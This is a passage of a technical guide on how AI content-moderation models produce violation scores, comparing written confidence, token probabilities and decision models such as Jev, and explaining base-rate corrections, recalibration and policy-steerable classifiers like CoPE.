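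The weights are public, so software could still read the probability of VIOLATION at the last word. But after the reasoning, that probability would mostly be close to 0 or 1, as Meta found with its own models. Filling the field with 1.0 for violations and 0.0 for everything else would be worse, because every threshold between those values would give the same decisions and a program that read the field would treat each verdict as certain.

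### Four ways to get a graded score

An operator who has only prompted a model, without training it to produce scores, can still get a number from it in several ways.

| Method | What the number measures | Possible values | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | the model's own estimate, stated in its answer | 101 on a scale from 0 to 100, though models use few of them | one request |
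| Severity level | how bad the content is | usually three to five | one request |
| Agreement among n answers | how consistently the model gives the same verdict | n + 1 | n requests |
| Label-token probability | how likely the model is to write a given verdict at that point | nearly continuous | one request, if the provider exposes it |

**A written number** works with any model that can follow instructions. A prompt might read:

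```
Judge the post below against the policy below.

POLICY: [numbered rules, definitions and exceptions]
POST: [content]

Estimate the probability that a majority of trained reviewers
applying this policy would call the post a violation.
Use a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainly
permitted, 50 means equally likely either way, and 100 means
certainly a violation. Rate how likely a violation is, not how
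harmful the post is.

Return only JSON with two fields:
"rule_ids": the rules that might apply
"violation_probability": your estimate
```

The software divides the number by 100 to get a violation score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar format for multiple-choice questions. The prompt also specifies the target, which is the judgment of a majority of reviewers.

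Many prompts ask instead for confidence in the verdict, which the software has to convert into a violation score. The result also depends on the rating scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, a study of automated grading, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and converted it to a confidence between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. A rating of 8 becomes 0.78 and a 5 becomes 0.44. A confidence of 0.44 is odd for a yes-or-no verdict because it implies that the opposite verdict is more likely.

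**A severity level** rates how serious a violation is, not how probable it is, but the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide mixes severity with confidence. It labels level SP2 "medium confidence", SP3 "strong confidence" and SP4 "maximum severity". The policy also tells the model to lower an unclear case by one level, so SP3 can contain both obvious pyramid schemes and possible phishing. People can still derive probabilities from the levels by labeling a sample of posts from each one. If 130 of 200 sampled posts at one level are violations, every post at that level can get a score of 0.65.

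**Agreement among repeated answers** is similar to Meta's averaging of label probabilities over several traces. It is simpler but just as coarse. In the grading study, all five answers agreed in 89.5% of cases, so an operator would pay for five requests and usually get a score of 0 or 1.

Access to **label-token probabilities** depends on the provider. In *Safety-Flag*, OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-4.1 mini but not for GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a moderation study, made them easier to read by assigning each possible answer a single digit, so the software had to compare only the tokens 0 to 3.

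### How well written confidence matches accuracy

*Safety-Flag* provides the most direct comparison for moderation. It collected both token probabilities and a written confidence from 1 to 10 for about 1,400 items. The table below shows the results in percent. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of verdicts, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. Lower is better, and ranking the verdicts at random would give roughly the model's overall error rate.

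| Model | Error rate | ECE, token | ECE, written | AURC, token | AURC, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 36.8 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 32.9 |

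For all six models, written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but ranked errors less well. OLMo-2-7B's written confidence had the lowest ECE in the table, but its AURC of 30.5% was close to the model's error rate of 32.2%, so an operator who sent the least confident verdicts to reviewers would find only slightly more errors than one who picked verdicts at random. Agreement among five answers ranked errors worst for five of the six models.

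Written confidence also keeps its calibration advantage only when no labelled data is available. After temperature scaling, the token probabilities had a lower ECE than the raw written confidence for every model except OLMo. *Safety-Flag* did not recalibrate the written numbers, which might also have improved.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also found that written confidence was better calibrated when seven models judged student answers against a rubric, a task much like applying a policy. The average ECE was 16.6% for written confidence, 22.9% for agreement among five answers from the same model and 23.5% for token probabilities. The best-calibrated model was gpt-oss-120b, the base of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, with an ECE of 10.0%. Changing its reasoning effort barely affected the result.

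Part of this success may come from the model writing similar numbers every time. On one dataset gpt-oss-120b was right 79.1% of the time, and most of its confidence values were between 0.7 and 0.9. A model that wrote 8 out of 10 for every answer would get a constant confidence of 0.78 and an ECE of about 1%, but its scores would not help the operator choose which answers to check. The real model did only moderately better than that. Averaged over the three datasets, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At a 5% error rate, even the best runs could automate only about 11% to 20% of the verdicts.

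Other work on judges gives a different order. *Calibrating LLM Judges* tested gpt-oss-20b on four datasets where the model picks the better of two AI responses. Agreement among ten answers had a lower ECE than written confidence on three of them, for example 9.8% against 15.2% on questions with objectively correct answers. On the same questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a lower ECE with written confidence, 13.1% against 20.8%. On the fourth dataset, which was easy, gpt-oss-20b's written confidence had an ECE of only 1.9%. A model that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, so a low ECE on easy content is weak evidence of good calibration on borderline posts.

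The disagreement is a good reason to combine signals and to state which confidence signal was tested, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to do. Bachar and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict whether a moderation verdict was right, using token probabilities, written confidence and labels for inconclusive cases. They compared the total cost of errors and human review on OpenAI's moderation dataset. With GPT-4o mini, trusting every verdict cost $127. Choosing cases for review by token probability alone cost at least $132, because it sent too many correct verdicts to human reviewers. The combined predictor cost $38. Leaving out the token features caused the largest cost increase for most models, and leaving out written confidence raised costs by about 5% to 15%. The predictor needed about 3,500 labelled cases for training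 on this dataset.

In that study, asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence without improving calibration, so the team left reasoning out of the reported results.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces self-reported confidence scores to work by Lin and colleagues in 2022 and reports that later studies consistently found overconfidence across models and subjects. Tian and colleagues argued in 2023 that models trained on human feedback often write scores that are better calibrated than their token probabilities, which fits the results in *Safety-Flag*. The written scores can still be poorly calibrated, however. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o's confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, and its ECE was between 39% and 47%, depending on how the researchers obtained the confidence.

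Newer models can do much better, though not reliably. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, where lower is better. Always answering 25% would have scored 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the constant answer. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) reports that a model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems and solved 10.3%. But about 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher stated probability than one it failed. Neither test involved moderation, but both suggest that even a stronger model's probabilities need to be checked against outcomes.

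### The case for verdicts

A reviewer can check the reason given for a verdict. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model cites two rules and explains that the content compares a protected class to animals. A reviewer can look up the rules and see whether the post makes that comparison. A score of 0.74 alone gives a reviewer no reasoning to check and doesn't help a user who wants to appeal.

A model's reasons can also show who should handle a case. Bachar and colleagues let the model answer "inconclusive" for two different reasons, missing evidence or an unclear policy definition, which a score of 0.5 would not distinguish. An experienced reviewer should handle cases with missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, while an unclear definition requires a change to the policy.

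A model that must answer with its first token can't write out its reasoning first, and this matters more when the policy is long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Checking content against many rules takes substantial reasoning, according to *LPG* (2026), a paper on a guard model that first selects the relevant rules and then names any that the content violates.

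Majumdar and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, using verdicts without scores. On the randomly sampled posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving Gemini past moderation decisions worked almost as well as giving it written instructions, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much. An operator without scores can therefore edit the policy to change how many posts are flagged, which partly replaces a threshold, but can't predict how large the change will be.

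Both arguments have limits. In OpenAI's early tests, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens and could handle about 10,000, so Meta's full policy would be far too long. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented policy language. Even a sincere-looking reason doesn't settle a disputed case. When two models in the Bluesky study disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, and two human judges agreed only weakly on which model had decided better (Cohen's kappa of 0.27).

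The last argument for verdicts is that they avoid false precision. A written score of 0.83 looks like a measurement, and an operator may set a threshold of 0.80 without checking what either number means. With bare verdicts, the operator can still use labelled data to estimate the probability of a violation given each verdict. Gemini 3.5's precision on the random Bluesky posts was 0.55, so a flagged post had about a 55% chance of being a violation. Its recall of 0.67 and the 2.7% base rate imply a chance of about 0.9% for a post it did not flag. Both probabilities hold for that stream of posts, and the first shows that automatically blocking flagged posts would remove many permitted ones.

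Without a score, the operator cannot rank the flagged posts by how likely they are to violate the policy. If automatic blocking requires 90% precision and the verdicts have 55%, the operator cannot block every flagged post automatically, and cannot pick out the ones that are safest to block or decide which ones a reviewer should see first.

### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Adding a third verdict recovers some of that flexibility. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "unsafe" content as harmful in most settings and "safe" content as acceptable in most settings. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or that some applications allow and others prohibit. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), or send it to a person.

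The team needed examples of this label, which were rare in its data. It split the training set in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models lenient and others strict. The models trained on one half then judged the other half, and the team labelled an item controversial where the lenient and strict models disagreed. The label therefore marks content that falls between a strict cutoff and a loose one. It doesn't mean that the chance of a violation is 50%. Estimating the share of controversial posts that break a particular platform's rules requires that platform's own labels.

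The choice of mode can greatly affect F1. On ToxicChat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the Aegis dataset, it scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0% for English prompts uses the better mode for each dataset, which requires knowing the test results. Using either mode for every dataset gives an average of about 86%.

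## Jev: the dispute over probabilities sold as calibrated

gpt-oss-safeguard returns a verdict without a probability. Jev, which the startup TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns probabilities and writes no text at all. It is a decision model, meaning that the caller fixes the possible answers in advance and the model spreads probability over them. TypeSafe sells Jev for any quick judgment that software has to make, such as sorting support tickets or checking a command before an AI agent runs it. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, also lists guardrails and jailbreak detection among its uses. The post promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer, and critics disputed that promise within days.

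Competitors followed quickly. By October 20, OpenAI had a Decisions API, and Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare had their own decision models (Saha, 2026, *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*). Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 for routing, classification and verification (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) already compared eight such models. Red Hat compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency (Cyril, 2026, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*), so companies are considering replacing guard models with decision models.

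### Three kinds of question

A request to Jev contains a state, which is the text or structured data to judge, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe's *Introduction* describes three question types, called Noul, Choice and Score. The examples below are real answers recorded in *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from the independent benchmark site Jevals.

| Type | State and question | Answer |
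|---|---|---|
| Noul (yes or no) | An email demands a $2.99 customs fee. Is it a phishing attempt? | 0.96 for "yes" |
| Choice (up to 255 options) | A coding agent wants to overwrite the main branch of a project. Run, ask or block? | "ask" 0.50, "block" 0.49 |
| Score (2 to 10 ordered levels) | A review praises the view but not the service. How positive is it? | "mixed" 0.69, "positive" 0.31 |

Noul, short for Bernoulli, is the natural question type for moderation. The operator puts the post in the state and asks whether it breaks a rule, and the answer is the violation score. A Score question returns a position on a scale. In the example, the levels start at 0, with "mixed" at 1 and "positive" at 2, so the result is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. If the levels describe how harmful a post is, the result measures severity rather than the probability of a violation.

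Jev evaluates each question separately, and extra questions add little time. An operator with ten policies can therefore check a post against all of them in one request, while Shieldstral needs ten requests. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

Some quirks of Jev's outputs matter for thresholds. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the launch, reports that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and that 4 of 510 labels changed when one team resent identical requests. The names of the options can also override their definitions. When researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions, the chance that Jev ranked a positive case above a negative one fell from 81.5% to 58.1%. Neutral option names are safer for an operator who writes a moderation policy as a Choice question.

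Nobody outside TypeSafe knows how Jev computes its probabilities. Most of the open imitations that Tang and Zheng describe apply the softmax to the tokens of the allowed answers, roughly as Shieldstral does. In the papers that made a fair comparison, a purpose-built decision model was not clearly more accurate than an ordinary language model whose probabilities were computed this way.

### What TypeSafe has disclosed

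TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, or RLCD. Almeida contrasts it with two established methods, one that rewards answers people prefer and one that rewards answers a program can verify. RLCD is supposed to reward honest probabilities. TypeSafe has not published the reward, the architecture or the training data.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a test on political science data, notes that TypeSafe's chief executive told a reporter that Jev's training data are entirely synthetic. TypeSafe presents RLCD as a way to train language models further after their initial training, which suggests that Jev started from an existing model that TypeSafe hasn't named. TypeSafe also lists nine known weaknesses, including that Jev reads questions literally, counts poorly and loses accuracy when the state contains a lot of irrelevant text. The list also includes indirect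 meaning and adversarial content, both of which are common in moderation.

RLCD might resemble the Brier-style reward in *SanSi*, and two open decision models add a Brier term to cross-entropy training. But any reward of this kind teaches the model the frequencies in its training data. If Jev's data are synthetic, TypeSafe chose their base rates when it generated them, and operators don't know those rates.

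TypeSafe publishes no calibration metrics and explains its claim in weaker terms than the claim itself. Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking and could be true of a badly calibrated model.

TypeSafe also measures calibration indirectly. According to *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), the launch post uses the predictions of the largest external models as reference probabilities. If those models gave a type of post a violation probability of 0.90 but reviewers called 70% of such posts violations, Jev would pass TypeSafe's test by answering 0.90, even though that is 20 percentage points above the rate an operator's reviewers found.

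### One score, two base rates

The best-known objection comes from Molas (2026), who argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a model can be calibrated only for a particular stream of data. This objection would apply even if TypeSafe had published excellent figures. Two companies can define spam the same way but receive different mail. If both send Jev the same message and question, they get the same probability, although the share of such messages that are spam may differ between them. That probability may then be calibrated for one company but not the other.

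Bayes' theorem shows how large the error can be. Let s be the score, y = 1 a violation, y = 0 a permitted post and π the base rate. The odds of a violation among posts with score s are

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid s)}{P(y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how often violations and permitted posts receive this score. Suppose it stays the same on a second platform with base rate π′. Only the last factor changes, so

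$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a score of 0.70 is calibrated on a stream where half of the items are violations, the old odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If only 1% of items on the second platform are violations, the multiplier is 1/99 and the new odds are 0.0236, which is a probability of about 2.3%.

Counting posts gives the same answer. Suppose 700 of 5,000 violations (14%) and 300 of 5,000 permitted posts (6%) score 0.70. A stream of 10,000 posts with a 1% base rate has 100 violations and 9,900 permitted posts. At the same rates, 14 violations and 594 permitted posts score 0.70, so 14 of the 608 posts with that score, or 2.3%, are violations.

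The table applies the correction to other scores.

| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | Actual probability at a 10% base rate | Actual probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit difference, about 4.6 for a move from 50% to 1%, so an operator could move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. But Jev rounds its scores to two decimal places, which limits how precisely the operator can set the threshold. If its scores were calibrated at 50%, a post on the 1% platform would need a score of about 0.999 to have a 90% chance of being a violation. Jev would report that as 1.00, along with every other score of 0.995 or more, and a score of 0.995 corresponds to only a 67% chance.

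### When the correction fails

The derivation assumes that the second platform has fewer violations, but that its violations and its permitted posts each look like those on the first. That is often false. On a forum for survivors of abuse, people quote the threats they received, so permitted posts get high scores more often. If 12% rather than 6% of permitted posts there score 0.70, then 14 violations and 1,188 permitted posts share that score, and the probability that such a post is a violation is 1.2% instead of 2.3%.

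The correction can also make calibrated scores wrong. Imagine that 90% of blatant posts and 2% of mild posts are violations on every platform, and that a model gives them scores of 0.90 and 0.02. The base rate is 46% on a platform where half of the posts are blatant and the rest are mild, and 2.9% on a platform where only 1% are blatant. The scores are perfectly calibrated on both. Applying the odds correction on the second platform would lower the score for blatant posts from 0.90 to 0.24, although 90% of them are still violations. The assumption fails here because mild posts make up 2% of the violations on the first platform and 69% on the second.

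This example is also the best defence of TypeSafe's claim. One fixed score from a good enough model can be calibrated for all users, even if their base rates differ, as long as the text and the policy determine how likely a violation is and only the mix of posts varies. The title of Molas's post is therefore too strong, but he is right to argue in the body that the model "may" be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

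His objection holds when the same text is more likely to be a violation in one place than in another. "You're dead after this" is banter in most game chats but could well be a threat in a message to a politician. If 1% of such messages are threats in the game and 50% are threats in the politician's inbox, no single probability is right for both.

### Whether the prompt can carry the base rate

TypeSafe could answer that the operator should say where the message was posted. Jev's state accepts any text or structured data, so it can include a description of the platform, the preceding conversation or a sentence such as "about 1% of posts here break this rule". The two operators would then send different inputs and could receive different scores. This is mathematically possible, but it is an open question whether models adjust their scores by the right amount when given such information.

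The odds correction gives the right amount. If the stated base rate changes from 10% to 1% and all else is equal, the odds should fall by a factor of 11, which lowers the logit difference by 2.4. A post that scored 0.50 should drop to 0.083. A model that lowered the logit difference by half as much would give 0.23, and one that lowered it by one and a half times as much would give 0.027.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how six openly available language models adjust to a base rate stated in the prompt, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and the prompt stated how common each kind was. The untrained versions adjusted too little, and most of the trained ones adjusted too much. Jev was not among the models, but the results are a reason to doubt that a sentence about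 the base rate will produce a calibrated score.

The direct evidence on Jev is limited and unfavourable. Molas cites posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. Islam cites a stress test with 400 rolls of a fair die, in which Jev chose face 1 every time with an average probability of 82.9% and was right 19.0% of the time. These should be the easiest cases, because the true probability follows from the prompt alone. But they are odd questions for a model built to classify text, so they may overstate how miscalibrated Jev is on ordinary posts.

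An operator can check this by sending a few hundred posts twice, with a different stated base rate each time, and comparing the logits. But if the operator knows the base rate, it is easier to leave it out of the prompt and correct the scores in software, where the size of the adjustment is certain. The correction also requires knowing the base rate at which Jev's scores are calibrated, if there is one.

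### Tests on 44 benchmarks

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one set of scores can be calibrated for many streams. They collected 7,193 items from 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including complying with harmful requests, leaking private information and producing biased text. For most benchmarks, they used a fixed template to write a Noul question, such as whether the response shows a named behaviour. Most labels came from the benchmarks' own automatic scorers.

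Jev ranked the items well. On the median benchmark, it scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted item 88.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.7% with all benchmarks pooled, but the median was 16.8% when ECE was computed for each benchmark separately. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 7.4% in samples as small as the individual benchmarks.

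Pooling benchmarks can hide calibration errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 30% of the items scored 0.50 are violations in one benchmark and 70% are in another of the same size, the pooled rate is 50%, which matches the score, but an operator with either kind of traffic sees an error of 20 points. A vendor that measured calibration only on a large mixed test set could therefore honestly report an excellent figure that no single customer would see. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's average score missed the actual share of violations by 12.5 points on the median benchmark, which is the pattern Molas predicted.

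The team then tried to correct the scores without labels. The method starts with a guess at the base rate, applies the odds correction to every score, uses the average corrected score as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. This lowered the median F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. The benchmarks evidently differ in more than their base rates. The method requires content within each class to stay the same, and there is little reason to expect that in a collection that ranges from jailbreaks to privacy leaks.

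Choosing the threshold from ten labelled items helped more, raising the median F1 to 0.793. The gains came mainly on benchmarks where Jev ranked items well but gave nearly all of them low scores. On the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, a threshold of 0.5 was already about as good as a fitted one, and fitting one on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

The part of the study closest to moderation uses human labels for replies to harmful requests. On 1,360 replies in the StrongREJECT dataset, Jev agreed with the human labels about as well as the dataset's own scorer, a prompted GPT-4o mini, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.809 against 0.811. Jev also ranked the replies better than the scorer did. The exception was GPT-3.5, one of the four models that wrote the replies. On its replies, Jev's kappa was 0.668 against the scorer's 0.790, and the best possible threshold raised Jev's only to 0.688.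 The policy and the type of content were the same, so changing the model that writes the text was enough to make Jev's scores less useful.

### Answers that do not add up

Some miscalibration can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. For example, a sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. They asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Since only one label applies, the three probabilities should add up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.14.

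If the scores for a label are calibrated, their average equals the share of items with that label. The three shares add up to 1 whatever the base rates and however anyone labels the items. The three averages add up to 1.14, so the scores for at least one label are miscalibrated on these items.

The probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked both whether a label applied and whether it did not, the sum of the two probabilities was off from 1 by 0.064 on average. Variation between identical requests explained only about a fifth of that gap. A moderation team could get a similar shift by changing "does this post break the rule?" to "does this post comply with the rule?". Noul and Choice questions about the same label gave probabilities that differed by 0.09.

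Jev was still more consistent than the study's alternative, an open language model called Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen missed by 0.293 when the team read its first-token probabilities and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities as text. TypeSafe states that answers to separately asked questions need not satisfy such identities, and that a Choice answer is relative to the options offered while a Noul answer is absolute. This is a fair warning to developers, but TypeSafe is also conceding that at least some of the numbers are not strictly probabilities.

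### Verne's banking test

The most practical test comes from Verne, a software consultancy. On September 30, 2026, Islam, a data engineer there, had Jev sort 1,232 customer messages from the public Banking77 dataset into 77 categories. The task was one large Choice question, not moderation, so the confidence applied to the best of the 77 options. The results don't show how Jev's yes-or-no scores behave when violations are rare.

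Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Most of the gap came from the remaining answers, which had an average confidence of about 80% and an accuracy of about 67%. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. An operator could automate the answers with a confidence of 1.0 and make few mistakes, but a rule such as "accept anything above 0.6" would let through many more errors than expected from the stated confidence.

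Islam then fitted one temperature on 50 labelled messages and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits. The median ECE fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. Using 400 labels brought it only to 5.8%, because 50 are enough to fit a single number. Some of the remaining error comes from the 6.2% of messages where Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, which stays 0 at any temperature.

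Verne recommends choosing the cutoff from measured precision instead of trusting the stated confidence. With a target of 95% precision, 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review.

TypeSafe could not fix the problem by applying one temperature for all customers. The banking scores needed a temperature above 1, but in an audit of Texas police crash reports by Rafe and Das, described by Islam and by Tang and Zheng, the scores were not extreme enough. The best fit multiplied the logits by 1.63, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.6. The crash scores also overstated how common the recorded features were, at 4.8% compared with 2.7% in the human labels. Recalibration on labelled reports reduced the calibration error from 2.3% to 0.7%.

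In a study of social science texts, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the written confidence of most language models, but worse than that of the best three. Some cheap language models were better calibrated than Jev after a single temperature was fitted. Jev's advantage is therefore mostly speed and price. In the test by Guo and colleagues, one pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30 with Jev and $18.96 with the language models that normally score them.

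### What recalibration needs

Molas advises operators to treat Jev's outputs as scores that rank well and to recalibrate them on a few hundred of their own labelled examples. He suggests Platt scaling, which replaces the logit z with

$$z' = a z + b$$

and fits both a and b to the labels. The factor a does the work of a temperature. The constant b moves all the scores up or down together, which is exactly the base-rate correction derived above. Temperature scaling lacks this constant, so it could not turn the score of 0.70 into 2.3%.

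A few hundred labels are enough if both answers are common. If 1% of posts are violations, 300 random posts contain about three of them, which is too few to fit two parameters reliably. Collecting 50 violations at random would take about 5,000 labels. The operator can reduce the work by labelling more of the high-scoring posts and weighting each label to correct for the uneven sampling. Without those weights, the fitted b would reflect the base rate of the labelled sample instead of the platform's, and the recalibrated scores would be too high.

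## PolicyLM and CoPE: whether the score follows the written policy

Recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it can't make a model follow a rule it ignores. A guard model with a fixed definition of harm may give a post 0.95 under both a policy that forbids it and one that permits it. Steerability is the degree to which a model's judgments change correctly when the policy text changes. PolicyLM-1.7B from Musubi and CoPE-B-S1 from Zentropi, two small decision models from October 2026, are meant to be steerable. Unlike Jev, both have public weights, and their makers built them for moderation.

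### Several scores in one pass

Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe a model with 1.7 billion parameters that takes the operator's policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, fast enough for live chat. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, says this takes under 50 milliseconds and that the design was influenced by GLiNER, a 2024 model for finding names of people, places and other entities in text.

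Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the page for a smaller version, explains how the model produces its scores. The software joins a task description, the categories and the content into one text, in that order, with a special marker before each category. A category is a short name with one or two lines of rules. The network is an encoder, so each position can draw on the text before and after it. The internal state at a category's marker can therefore reflect both the rule and the content, and the software turns each of these states into a probability. The policy and content must together fit within 2,048 tokens, which rules out a policy of several thousand words.

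CoPE-B-S1 accepts requests in Jev's format, with one yes-or-no question for each policy and up to 26 questions per request. It writes no text. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the software reads every answer from a single pass over the input, and it processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for each new post. This saves a lot of computation when the policies are several pages long and the posts are one sentence.

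When one prompt contains several policies, the verdict on one can sway the verdict on another. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions one policy at a time when accuracy matters most. This misses some errors, because if another policy in the prompt pushes a score from 0.60 to 0.02, the decision no longer looks uncertain and nobody reruns it. An operator can test for this by scoring a few hundred posts under each policy alone, then under all policies together in two different orders.

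### Training on contradictory labels

The training method comes from the first CoPE paper, in which Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) labelled the same content under policies that contradict each other. They started with a moderately strict policy in each of seven areas, such as hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, then wrote four variations, from very permissive to very strict.

An invented post might say that families from a certain country should not be allowed to rent in the neighbourhood. The two most permissive of the five hate speech policies might prohibit only threats and comparisons to animals, so the label is "permitted". The other three also prohibit calls to exclude people by nationality, so the label is "violation". A model that doesn't use the policy has to give the post the same score in all five cases, and the best such score is 0.60, with an average cross-entropy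 of 0.67. A model that uses the policy can bring that loss close to zero.

In some areas the team also made smaller changes, removing one group or definition from a policy and leaving the rest word for word. For example, removing nationality from the list of protected groups makes the invented post permitted under all five policies. With three to five such edits per policy, each of these areas had roughly 15 to 25 versions.

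A model could also take the opposite shortcut and flag everything under a strict policy. For a later experiment, Zentropi built a training set in which every text had both labels under different policies and every policy had both labels across different texts. A March 2026 post, reproduced on webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai*, describes this set and gives the example of a complaint about an incompetent coworker, which scored 1.000 under a policy against personal insults and 0.000 under a policy against threats of violence. This case is easy because the two policies cover different subjects. Shieldstral's contrastive pairs serve a similar purpose across categories, while CoPE's method also varies strictness within one category.

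Contradictory labels teach a model to read only if the policies are clear. If a policy just says "no offensive content", a general sense of what offends people is enough to predict most labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore tested each policy for ambiguity:

1. They wrote a policy and had a language model rephrase it as heavily as possible without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that ran on GPT-4, labelled the same content under both wordings.
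3. The team reviewed the items whose two labels differed and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity.
4. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

This "binocular labeling" saved the team from labeling most items by hand. However, if SafetyKit misunderstood both wordings in the same way, the labels matched and nobody reviewed them. The method also suits rules that can be stated precisely. The team left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intended, as many real policies do.

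### What the first model achieved

The first model, CoPE-A-9B, is a fine-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It answers with a single token, 1 or 0. The team tested it on texts and policy variations held out of training. The table shows F1 in percent, with dashes where a model's fixed categories don't cover the area.

| Test set | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
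|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Toxicity, internal | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content, internal | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, internal | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment, internal | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |

A small model matched or beat GPT-4o on every comparison in the table. The largest gap, on harassment, arose because GPT-4o found only 17% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation.

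The last row matters most because Ethos is a public dataset that the team did not write. Llama Guard 3 came within one point of CoPE on Ethos but trailed it by 17 points on the internal hate speech set. An explanation favourable to CoPE is that Ethos probably uses a conventional idea of hate speech, so a model with fixed categories loses little by ignoring the policy. A less favourable one, which may also be true, is that CoPE benefits on the internal sets because their policies and labels came from the same team, and in the same format, as its training data.

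The results also don't isolate the effect of the training method, since the tables contain no version of Gemma 2 trained without contradictory labels. All the tests were in English.

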